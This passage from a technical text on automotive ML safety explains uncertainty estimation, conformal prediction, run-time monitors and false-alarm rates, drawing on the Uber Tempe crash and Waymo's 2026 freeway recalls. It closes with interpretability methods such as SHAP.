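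The definitions also conflict. *Position* (2025), a paper on agents built from language models, considers a case in which only two explanations remain and they completely contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement, but near zero if it means the number of explanations still possible. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that no definition can make epistemic uncertainty both the disagreement term in the calculation above and the part that disappears with more training data. Some uncertainty remains however much of the usual data a team collects, but a single observation of a different kind removes it. For example, a million more images from roads where nobody wears a poncho would teach the detector nothing about ponchos. According to *Position* (2026), a separate paper, researchers often redefine these terms without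 saying so.

A practical safety requirement names the calculation used to estimate uncertainty, because wording such as "Epistemic uncertainty shall be low" could mean several things. For example, the requirement could set a limit on the disagreement among five named networks, which can be tested.

### Correcting scores and combining networks

The methods in most common use differ greatly in what they need and what they cost:

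| Method | Inputs | Output | Work before release | Work per image in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Finished network, labelled images kept out of training | Corrected probability | Less than a second of fitting | One division per logit |
| Deep ensemble | Training data | Average probability and a measure of disagreement | Training of about 5 to 10 networks | 5 to 10 runs |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Training data | As for an ensemble | Training of one network | About 100 runs |
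| Variational inference | Training data, assumptions about likely weights | As for an ensemble | Difficult training, about twice as many parameters | About 100 runs |
| Conformal prediction | Any finished model, about 1,000 labelled examples kept out of training | Set of answers, or an interval | Sorting a list | One comparison per possible answer |

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T before the network converts the logits to scores. Engineers freeze the network, run it on the labelled images and choose the T that gives the lowest loss. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, because its logit falls from 2.2 to 1.1. The detector still ranks objects in the same order, but the team has to convert its decision threshold. With T = 2, SMIRK's threshold of 0.448 would become 0.474.

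Temperature scaling works remarkably well for such a simple method on data like those used to fit it. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of their 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent. But a single temperature cannot correct overconfidence at some scores and underconfidence at others. In the example with 1,000 outputs, T = 2 would correct the scores of 0.9 but lower those of 0.6 to 0.55, although 70 per cent of the outputs with that score are correct. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the share of correct outputs in its group, could correct both.

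A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Every network processes each image, and the software averages their probabilities. The networks tend to agree on familiar images because the training data constrained their answers there, and they can disagree more on other images. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed the method as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods. It recommends training each network with a proper scoring rule, a loss such as cross-entropy that is lowest on average when the network predicts the true probabilities. At 30 frames per second, an ensemble of five networks requires 150 network runs per second.

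Bayesian methods start from the fact that many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. Instead of choosing one, they assign a probability to each setting and average over them:

P(y | x, data) ≈ (1 ÷ S) · Σ P(y | x, wₛ)

Here w₁ to w_S are S sets of weights drawn according to how well they fit the data and the initial assumptions. Exact calculation is infeasible with millions of weights, so engineers approximate it. Variational inference learns an average and a spread for each weight and draws from these. Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random selection of neurons on every run, in training and in use, so each run uses a slightly different network. Ovadia and colleagues drew 128 samples per image, which would mean 3,840 runs per second at 30 frames per second. They also found variational inference hard to get working on large datasets. A small ensemble is usually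 more realistic for a car's computer.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it as a way to turn any rough measure of uncertainty into a rigorous one. For 95 per cent coverage, the steps are:

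1. Take 999 labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. For each, calculate an error score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest. Call it q.
4. For a new input, keep every answer whose error score would be at most q.

The general rule is to take the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of calibration examples, α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 999 and α = 0.05, the position is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950.

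The rule works because the new example's error score, calculated with its true answer, is equally likely to take any position in a ranking of all 1,000 scores if the examples come from the same source. It therefore has a 95 per cent probability of being among the 950 smallest, in which case it is no larger than q and the set contains the right answer. A poor model gets the same coverage, but its sets are so large that they are of little use.

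Suppose q is 0.85, so the set keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. For the pedestrian in the poncho, the detector gives 0.31 to "pedestrian" and 0.69 to "something else". The set contains both, which signals to the rest of the software that a pedestrian is still possible. If the score for "pedestrian" had been 0.05, the set would have contained only "something else", the wrong answer.

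The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the 1,000 examples is equally likely. Independent examples from one distribution meet this condition. The assumption fails when the calibration set was recorded in summer and the new example comes from a winter drive, or when the 999 calibration examples are video frames that show only a dozen people.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With a given set of 999 examples, the true coverage will usually lie between about 93.5 and 96.5 per cent. With 99 examples, it can easily be anywhere from 90 to 98 per cent. With fewer than 19, the position given by the rule is beyond the end of the list, so the prediction set has to include every possible answer.

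### What 95 per cent coverage can hide

Coverage is an average over inputs too. If a tenth of cases occur at night, coverage of 97 per cent by day and 77 per cent at night still gives

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%

The right answer is then missing from 3 per cent of the sets by day and 23 per cent at night. The guarantee would still hold if all the errors fell on one group. For safety, the most worrying group is often pedestrians. If they make up 5 per cent of objects, software that always returned "not a pedestrian" would achieve exactly 95 per cent coverage.

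Engineers can prevent this by calibrating each group separately, with one value of q for the day and another for the night. Each group then has its own 95 per cent guarantee, but it needs its own calibration examples, and the car's software has to identify which group applies. Engineers can also calibrate separately for each true class, so that the sets for real pedestrians contain "pedestrian" 95 per cent of the time. The software does not need the true class in advance, because it checks each possible answer against the q for that answer. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that, in general, no method can guarantee 95 per cent for every possible input, so somebody has to choose the groups.

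A related method, conformal risk control, limits other errors, such as the average share of pedestrians that the detector misses in an image. Engineers lower the detection threshold until the share missed on the calibration data falls slightly below the target. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10 per cent, that share must be 9.91 per cent or less. This method suits a braking function better than general coverage does because it directly limits missed pedestrians, which are the dangerous error.

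### Uncertainty after a shift

Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of these estimates on shifted data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways at five strengths and also tested text and advertising data. The quality of the uncertainty estimates fell as the shift grew for every method, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually mean good calibration on shifted data. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score under shift than no correction. Ensembles did best in most tests, and an ensemble of five networks achieved most of the gain of much larger ones. The study dates from 2019 and used networks that are now small, so it does not show whether better models have solved the problem.

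As of August 2026, good calibration on clear satellite or aerial images did not ensure good calibration under cloud. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into numbers for a simple classifier to use. Fifteen were pretrained, some on satellite or aerial images and some on ordinary photographs. On clear images, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.04. Medium simulated cloud reduced accuracy from 84 to 34 per cent and made nearly every model overconfident. For the encoders trained on satellite or aerial images, the ECE rose to 0.400, and temperature scaling fitted on clear images left it at 0.403. The models' calibration ranking on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud, so a buyer could not use clear-image results to choose a model that would be well calibrated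 under cloud.

Methods that need more computation helped only partly. An ensemble slightly lowered one encoder's calibration error under medium cloud but raised it under the heaviest cloud. A Gaussian process (a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data) roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear images to about 0.11. Under heavy corruption, leaving out the least confident 10 per cent of outputs no longer improved accuracy, because the classifiers made many of their errors with high confidence. These results come from simulated disturbances and simple classifiers on frozen encoders, so a fully trained detector might do better or worse.

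*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) found the same pattern in numerical predictions. It compared 12 methods, each with a target of 95 per cent coverage, on seven engineering datasets. On data like the training data, the conformal methods achieved at least 94.6 per cent coverage on every dataset. Under a milder shift, a deep ensemble's coverage averaged 91 per cent but was 81 per cent in its worst subgroup. Under the hardest shifts, such as concrete older than any in the training data, average coverage fell to between 40 and 75 per cent for the 11 methods that always give an interval.

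The methods failed in different ways. For buildings with more window area than any in the training data, methods based on decision trees predicted the heating demand they had learned for the largest window area, and their intervals contained the true value less than 5 per cent of the time. A Gaussian process's intervals contained every true value in one ship dataset, but they were twice as wide as the full range of possible values. Deep ensembles gave wider intervals where their errors were larger, but the intervals were still too narrow. Disagreement among an ensemble's members may therefore still be useful for ranking cases by risk when its stated probabilities are no longer accurate.

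### A lidar detector at a distance and in rain

A car's software can use uncertainty to discard doubtful detections. ISO 21448 requires engineers to evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions, which are specific conditions that can set off hazardous behaviour. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (October 2026) asked whether an uncertainty threshold chosen in one condition still works in another. Their detectors find cars in the point clouds of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

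Each detector was an ensemble of four networks. One uncertainty measure was 1 minus the average overlap between the networks' boxes, and the other was 1 minus their average confidence. The software accepted a detection if its uncertainty was below a threshold. Patel and Jung set a limit on the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, averaged over frames. To choose the threshold, they tested candidates statistically, starting with the strictest, and stopped at the first failure. If the frames are independent, the chosen threshold meets the limit with 95 per cent probability, but only for data like those used to choose it.

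They then applied the threshold unchanged elsewhere. These three transfers exceeded a trial limit of 10 per cent wrong detections when each frame counted as independent:

| Change of condition | Uncertainty measure | Area under the curve (AUC) | Share of all detections that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI dataset | Box overlap | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes dataset | Confidence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
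| nuScenes to KITTI, with a separate detector | Box overlap | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain the AUC did not fall, so uncertainty still separated wrong detections from correct ones about as well as before. However, the average share of wrong detections among those accepted rose from about 9 to 17 per cent. There were more wrong detections to begin with, and they were spread differently over the frames. From nuScenes to KITTI the AUC improved, but the median uncertainty of correct detections fell from 0.23 to 0.12, so the old threshold was too lenient. A good AUC is therefore no evidence that a threshold will remain suitable when conditions change. Rain and clear scenes differed in location and traffic, so the study does not show that rain itself caused the change.

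At a stricter limit of 1 per cent, some transferred thresholds still passed, but they accepted at most 29 per cent of the correct detections. Thresholds chosen in the condition of use did little better, with a median of at most 33 per cent, so much of this loss is due to the strict limit. Each correct detection that the software discards is a real car missing from the motion planner's input. Patel and Jung therefore call for a target on missed objects as well as the one on wrong detections.

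The most important result is that the datasets have too few recordings to demonstrate an error limit of 1 per cent. Frames from one recording are not independent, so the recording should be the unit. On that basis, only 5 of 240 tests were conclusive, none of them at the 1 per cent limit. For each condition, demonstrating that limit takes at least 299 recordings without an error to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, 24 of them in daytime rain, and the KITTI set has 45. The failures in the table are therefore warnings without a guaranteed error rate. They also come from one type of detector, which found only 40 per cent of the labelled cars on nuScenes.

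### Conformal prediction for shifted data

Weighted conformal prediction adapts the method to covariate shift, a change only in the mix of inputs. Every calibration example gets the weight

w(x) = probability of x in use ÷ probability of x in the calibration data

Suppose 10 per cent of 1,000 calibration images were taken at night, but 40 per cent of driving will be at night. Each night image then gets a weight of 4 and each day image a weight of about 0.67. The software calculates q from the weighted images instead of counting each image equally. If night images are harder, q rises and the sets become larger.

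The weights reduce the effective number of examples to (Σw)² ÷ Σw², which here is 1,000² ÷ 2,000 = 500. If an input is so unusual that it alone carries more than 5 per cent of the total weight, no finite q can guarantee 95 per cent coverage, and the method has to return every possible answer.

Lawal and colleagues found that, under hard shift, the weighted method gave no finite interval for 85 per cent of cases on average. Withholding an interval is reasonable when evidence is lacking, but it did not reliably prevent errors. For old concrete, the method gave finite intervals for only 3 per cent of cases, and a third of those intervals were wrong. The method assumes that the weights are known, that the calibration data include the kinds of input met in use, and that the relation between input and answer stays the same. It cannot detect a violation of the last assumption, such as a new definition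 of who counts as a pedestrian.

For slow drift, engineers can give recent examples more weight. The coverage is then at least

1 − α − 2 · Σ w̃ᵢ · εᵢ

where w̃ᵢ is the weight of example i as a share of the total and εᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how far its distribution differs from the current one. If every εᵢ is 0.02, the 95 per cent guarantee falls to about 91 per cent. Nobody knows the εᵢ exactly, so the formula explains why old data should count less but rarely gives a figure for a safety case. The method also needs a steady supply of right answers. A weather forecaster gets one every day, but a car that drives past an object usually never learns what it was.

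Calibrating separately for day and night is often the better choice for a pedestrian detector. The guarantees then hold for any mix of day and night, as long as the data distribution within each group stays the same. None of the variants covers a condition for which the team has no data.

### What an uncertainty requirement should fix

A requirement on uncertainty estimates is useful within tested conditions, where temperature scaling and conformal prediction work well and take very little computation. Because the estimates can fail under shift, and are then least reliable where they matter most, they should not be relied on outside those conditions. The requirement therefore has to state which conditions the tests cover.

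The choice of metric depends on which direction of error is dangerous, so this has to be settled first. If the software refrains from braking when the probability of a pedestrian is low, the dangerous error is a probability that is too low. Suppose a detector assigns a probability of 0.5 per cent to three objects in ten, and 4 per cent of these are pedestrians. The actual share is eight times the predicted one, but the error adds only 0.3 × 0.035, or about 0.01, to the ECE, so a limit on ECE would be unlikely to catch it. The sample requirement from the hazard analysis avoids this problem because it covers only objects with a predicted probability below 1 per cent. A probability that is too high can cause ghost braking, so a separate limit is needed at the upper end of the scale.

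An illustrative requirement with the missing parts added could read:

- Of the objects to which the detector assigns a pedestrian probability below 1 per cent, fewer than 1 per cent shall be pedestrians, with 95 per cent confidence.
- This shall hold separately by day, at night, in rain and for partly hidden objects, with the production camera.
- In each of these groups, at least 80 per cent of the objects that are not pedestrians shall receive a probability below 1 per cent.

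The second point specifies the conditions and subgroups. Each of the four groups needs its own 299 objects from separate encounters, so the test requires at least 1,196 objects, and more if any of them is a pedestrian. The third point is needed because a detector that never assigned a low probability would pass the first point but be useless.

The test data also have to be separate from the images used to fit T or q. Developers have to fit and test the estimate again after any change that requires a new robustness test, and after any change in the number of networks in an ensemble. If a condition is missing from the list, there is no evidence that the estimate is reliable in that condition, however confident the output, so the system needs another way to recognise such a condition while the car is driving.

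## Acting on uncertainty while the system runs

An uncertainty estimate can help prevent an accident only if the system acts on it. If the detector gives the pedestrian in the poncho a probability of 0.31 and the software only records the number, the car keeps driving. A run-time monitor, a separate check on an ML component in use, has to trigger an action based on the estimate while there is still time to prevent an accident.

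### From a signal to a safe response

The monitor produces a signal, such as a measure of how much the current image differs from the training images. If the software finds that the signal exceeds a threshold, a decision rule selects a response, such as slowing down, and the car carries it out.

The whole loop has to finish in the time available. Suppose a car travelling at 70 km/h is three seconds, or 58 metres, from a pedestrian. The car needs 27 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so the loop has about 1.6 seconds to finish.

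The decision rule depends on which error the engineers most want to avoid. Borg and colleagues gave SMIRK a monitor called an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images but does so poorly when they are unlike its training images. It checks objects that the detector has already classified as pedestrians, and SMIRK does not brake if the object looks too unfamiliar. This rule protects against ghost braking for a traffic cone, but it could also stop the car from braking for a person in unusual clothes. A team more worried about missed pedestrians could use the same signal as a reason to slow down.

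### What can raise the alarm

Engineers can choose among several monitors, or let a simpler system take over:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detector | One image, or the network's internal values for it | A score for how unusual the image is | It passes unusual images that resemble familiar ones inside the network, and flags harmless novelties |
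| Uncertainty wrapper | The model's output, plus measurements such as rain, light and position | An upper limit on the probability of error | It averages over every factor that nobody measures |
| SafeML | A batch of recent inputs and the training data | A statistical distance between the two | It needs many inputs, so it reacts slowly and overlooks single events |
| ODD-exit check | Position, map, time, speed, weather sensors | Inside or outside the ODD | It covers only the conditions engineers wrote down, and relies on correct maps and sensors |
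| Conventional channel | A separate sensor, such as radar | Its own command, such as braking | It is cruder, and may fail for the same reason as the learned component |

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, states that any performance guarantee requires inputs to fit the distribution identified during development. Out-of-distribution detectors try to check this for each input. A common one uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's internal values for an image lie from their average in training, relative to their usual spread. For example, if a single value averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an image with a value of 6.5 is five standard deviations away. With many values, the formula also accounts for how they vary together.

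Detectors that flag unusual inputs can be badly wrong. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that generative models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the training photographs. A recognition model may also handle an unusual image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. For example, it may recognise a person with a bright pink suitcase but miss someone in a grey coat.

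Uncertainty wrappers come from Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute, where Michael Kläs and Lena Sembach described them in 2019. A wrapper treats the ML component as a closed box. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups by measurable factors such as rain and darkness, and engineers count the errors in each group on held-out data. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs were wrong in daytime rain. The measured error rate is 2 per cent, and with 95 per cent confidence the true rate is below about 2.9 per cent. Another part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the car is outside its intended conditions. If that is 5 per cent, and every output outside those conditions counts as wrong, the combined limit is

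1 − (1 − 0.029) · (1 − 0.05) = 0.078, or 7.8 per cent

This figure is easier to defend than a raw score because an assessor can look up the counts behind it. But a person in a poncho gets the same figure as anyone else in the rain unless there is a way to measure unusual clothing.

SafeML compares the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data. One of its measures, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two cumulative curves. If 20 per cent of training images but 65 per cent of the last 100 images fall below a certain brightness, the distance is at least 0.45. For 100 independent images, chance alone would rarely produce a distance above 0.14. According to *Q-SafeML* (Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos, 2025), SafeML uses such distances to estimate a possible loss of accuracy and to call for human intervention, but tuning the threshold remains a challenge.

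Video makes this harder. At 30 frames per second, 100 frames last 3.3 seconds, during which a car at 70 km/h travels 65 metres. These frames all show much the same stretch of road, so they differ from the varied training set even when nothing is wrong. SafeML is therefore better suited to detecting over days that a fleet has moved into winter conditions than to reacting to one pedestrian.

An ODD-exit check is often a simple programmed rule that an assessor can review line by line. SMIRK's ODD, for example, excludes darkness and speeds above 70 km/h, which a car can check with a light sensor and a speedometer. Such a rule does not protect the pedestrian in the poncho, who crossed at noon on a permitted road, and it may react too late if a car drives into a fog bank.

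A conventional channel can act even when no monitor has detected a problem. ISO/IEC distinguishes several arrangements, including mechanisms that detect a problem and switch away from the AI component, and a supervision function that keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. For SMIRK, radar alone would be a poor replacement for the detector because it cannot distinguish people from cones. A radar channel could still brake for any object directly ahead when the camera is blinded. The conventional channel should have its own sensor, and engineers have to decide in advance which channel's command takes priority.

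In 2024 the German standards body DIN published DIN SPEC 92005, on uncertainty quantification in machine learning. It defines common terms, gives an overview of methods, and sets out requirements and recommendations for developing and using uncertainty estimates. A carmaker and its supplier can refer to it when they agree what an uncertainty figure means and how to check it. According to Dunn and two colleagues, SafeML is one of the few techniques it cites, though two of the three helped develop SafeML. A DIN SPEC needs less consensus than a full German standard. This one is also too general to set the alarm threshold for a particular car, because the threshold depends on the hazard.

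### Choosing a threshold

Selective prediction means using a model's output only when its uncertainty is low enough, and rejecting it otherwise. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = outputs accepted ÷ all outputs

selective risk = wrong outputs accepted ÷ outputs accepted

Coverage has a different meaning here than in conformal prediction. Engineers sort the test outputs by uncertainty, move the threshold step by step and plot selective risk against coverage. The result is the risk-coverage curve. Here are four points on an illustrative curve for 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong:

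| Coverage | Outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 90% | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| 70% | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| 50% | 500 | 4 | 0.8% |

Rejecting the most uncertain tenth of outputs removes 32 of the 50 errors. The gains then shrink, and lowering coverage from 70 to 50 per cent discards 200 more outputs to remove three errors. The model makes the last four errors with high confidence. With a perfect uncertainty estimate, the system would reject exactly the 50 wrong outputs, and the risk would reach zero at 95 per cent coverage.

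The curve doesn't show what happens to rejected outputs. A hospital can pass a rejected scan to a radiologist, who may have an hour to look at it, but a driving system that rejects an output must still control the car in the next second. Engineers must therefore account for the harm done by the fallback when they choose a threshold, and for a pedestrian detector they should count missed people separately from false detections when measuring risk. They also need a curve for each condition, because a threshold chosen in clear weather may let through far more errors in rain, as Patel and Jung found with lidar.

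### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one frame in 1,000 is out-of-distribution. A monitor catches 95 per cent of these frames and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the others. Among 100,000 frames, 100 are unusual and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary frames. The share of alarms that are right is

95 ÷ (95 + 4,995) = 0.019

or just under 2 per cent. At 30 frames per second, the monitor raises about 1.5 false alarms every second, or nearly 5,400 an hour.

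The monitor gives mostly false alarms because ordinary frames are so common, not because it is unusually poor. Even a small error rate on ordinary frames outweighs nearly perfect detection of rare ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would still leave about 108 false alarms an hour, and only about half of all alarms would be right. Researchers often compare out-of-distribution detectors at the threshold that lets 95 per cent of normal images pass, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent. A detector can therefore do very well in such a comparison and still raise too many false alarms to be useful as a trigger for braking.

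The number of false alarms a system can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm only saves the image for engineers to look at later, a monitor whose alarms are right 2 per cent of the time is quite useful, since it reduces 100,000 images to about 5,000 and keeps most of the unusual ones.

### Combining frames

A rule like Pai's for taxiway signs sharply reduces false alarms if errors are independent. Suppose the monitor acts only when at least 6 of 12 consecutive frames raise an alarm. If each ordinary frame has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, the probability that a group of 12 ordinary frames triggers the monitor is about 0.000011. There are 9,000 such groups in an hour, so the car would get about one false alarm in ten hours. If unusual frames fill one group in 1,000, there are nine of these groups an hour. The monitor catches practically all of them, and about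 99 per cent of its alarms are right. The rule delays the response by up to 0.4 seconds, a quarter of the 1.6 seconds in the braking example.

As with missed pedestrians, though, errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent. Suppose one group in a hundred shows something like low sun on a wet road, which sets off the monitor in 90 per cent of its frames, while the monitor goes off in about 4.1 per cent of frames in the other groups. The average is still 5 per cent, but the rule now produces about 90 false alarms an hour instead of one every ten hours, and only 9 per cent of alarms are right.

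Combining frames still helps in this case, because it cuts false alarms from 5,400 to 90. More frames from the same camera would remove few of the remaining 90. A second monitor helps more if it fails for different reasons from the first. If two monitors each miss 5 per cent of dangerous situations independently, both miss only 0.25 per cent, but if a dirty lens blinds both, the figure can be as high as 5 per cent. Test engineers should therefore measure how often two monitors fail together rather than multiply their separate rates.

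### When the safe response is dangerous

Braking when the system is uncertain moves part of the risk to other people. Suppose a driver follows 20 metres behind at 70 km/h and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake equally hard, the second travels 29 metres before its driver starts braking, and hits the first. Stopping completely on a freeway is also dangerous, because a stationary car in a live lane is a hazard.

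A graded response reduces this problem. For a weak signal, the car could slow gently for a second, from 70 to 63 km/h. This hardly disturbs the traffic behind and shortens a later emergency stop from 27 to 22 metres. Only a strong signal, or agreement between camera and radar, would justify hard braking.

Handing over to a person takes time. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself, and a car at 70 km/h covers 194 metres in ten seconds. SMIRK's radar logic raises its alert at four seconds, so asking the driver to take over is not a realistic fallback for emergency braking. Deciding what to show a driver who does take over is partly a matter of interpretability.

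An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. An automated driving system was in control, with an operator behind the wheel. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and other object. After each change, the system no longer used her earlier positions to predict her path.

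The system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such situations so that the software could verify the hazard or the operator could take control. The company had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking at a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

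The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, and its lack of measures against complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Uber had a plausible reason for delaying the brakes, but it left the decision to the operator without making sure the operator was paying attention. A better signal or a milder response would address the problem of false alarms, but the car had neither.

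The car, a Volvo, also had a simpler conventional channel in its own emergency braking system. Uber had switched this off while its own system was driving, because the radars could interfere with each other and the brake module could not prioritise between two sources of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These are the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that the car lost a useful fallback because the question of priority was unresolved. After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo system on and removed the one-second delay.

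### Waymo's freeway suspension

Driverless taxis have no operator to take over. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. The company reported no injuries or collisions in the construction-zone incidents.

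Waymo describes similar earlier incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In April, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says that in the May incidents the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

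A car may fail to recognise a closure and so have no signal to act on, or it may recognise the closure but wrongly give priority to another hazard. Waymo addressed both failures by improving recognition and changing the cars' priorities. The updated cars also slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which is a mild response to an uncertain signal. Waymo also made more remote assistance available, and freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

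It did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Waymo's explanation for the spring may not hold for the autumn, because the software had changed in between. The regulator gave the recurrence as its reason. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes its spokesperson as saying the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

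The interim remedy for all 4,488 vehicles is to stay off freeways. This ODD restriction is crude, but unlike a monitor that detects cones, it requires only the car's position and a map of the freeways, so the car does not have to recognise a closure. However, passengers lose freeway trips, and some may drive themselves instead, which is not necessarily safer.

A second recall concerned when a stopped car should move again. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. When a car stops for a signal and then loses sight of it, that loss is weak evidence that the danger has passed. Engineers can require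 stronger evidence for moving off than for stopping, such as a clear view of the junction for several seconds, although this will cause some unnecessary waiting.

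## Interpretability: who needs it and what it can prove

Engineers can specify interpretability only once they know who needs it and what that person has to decide. After the accident with the pedestrian in the poncho, for example, several people would want to know why the detector gave the image a score of 0.31. To correct the error, a developer would look for the feature that lowered the score. An assessor would ask whether other clothes could have the same effect. An investigator would have to reconstruct what the camera, radar and software did in the last three seconds. The driver could have acted on a warning before the accident but had no time for an explanation.

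### EASA's two kinds of explainability

EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from March 2024, distinguishes two kinds of explainability by their users. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. It should strengthen the link between input and output, reveal remaining bias and help rule out unintended behaviour. Operational explainability is for people who work with the system, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers.

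How much explanation these users need depends on the division of labour. EASA sees no new need for explanation if a system only highlights other aircraft on a display. A pilot who has to accept or reject a recommended diversion needs reasons. A fully autonomous aircraft has no user to inform. Developers and investigators need explanations in all these cases. The next version of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, extends the guidance to operations where the user is remote or absent.

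EASA lists five attributes for assessing an operational explanation: understandability, relevance, level of detail, timeliness and validity. The right time for an explanation depends on the situation. A crew should be told in advance that the system will lower the undercarriage, because this changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, a real-time explanation does not help, so a braking system like SMIRK can explain its action after the car has stopped.

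Validity is the least developed of the five attributes. EASA expects developers to ensure that each explanation is valid but does not suggest how to show this, though it does for the other four.

For accident investigators, EASA asks mainly for recordings that let them reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify when cooperation between system and user broke down. Investigators of the Uber crash needed this kind of record to establish that the car's classification of Elaine Herzberg kept changing.

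### What each method returns

Interpretability methods produce very different things:

| Method | What it returns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently interpretable model | The model itself, such as a short list of rules | Often, enough accuracy on images |
| SHAP | A number for each input feature | Which features cause which |
| Grad-CAM | A heat map over the image | What it was about the marked region that mattered |
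| Counterfactual explanation | A changed input that gets a different output | Other changes with the same effect |
| Concept-based method | A number for each concept, such as "stripes" | Concepts that nobody tried |
| Mechanistic method | A diagram of parts inside the network and their connections | Most of the network |
| Structural causal model | A graph with arrows from causes to effects, and equations | Variables that nobody recorded |
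| Reasoning trace | Text that accompanies an action | Proof that the stated reason led to the action |

A person can work through an inherently interpretable model by hand. Cima and colleagues cite a small decision tree and a linear formula with fewer than ten meaningful variables as examples. The other methods explain all or one aspect of a model that is too large to work through by hand.

SHAP is a feature-attribution method, which means it divides a model's score among the features of the input. It does this with Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for sharing a joint gain. Suppose a detector's score is 0.1 when both the person and the background are hidden, 0.5 with only the person visible, 0.3 with only the background visible and 0.9 with both. Revealing the person raises the score by 0.4 when the background is hidden and by 0.6 when it is visible, so the person's Shapley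 value is the average, 0.5. Revealing the background raises the score by 0.2 or 0.4, which averages 0.3. The two values add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The background accounts for 37.5 per cent of that rise, so this detector would fail the sample requirement that 80 per cent of the influence come from inside the pedestrian's box.

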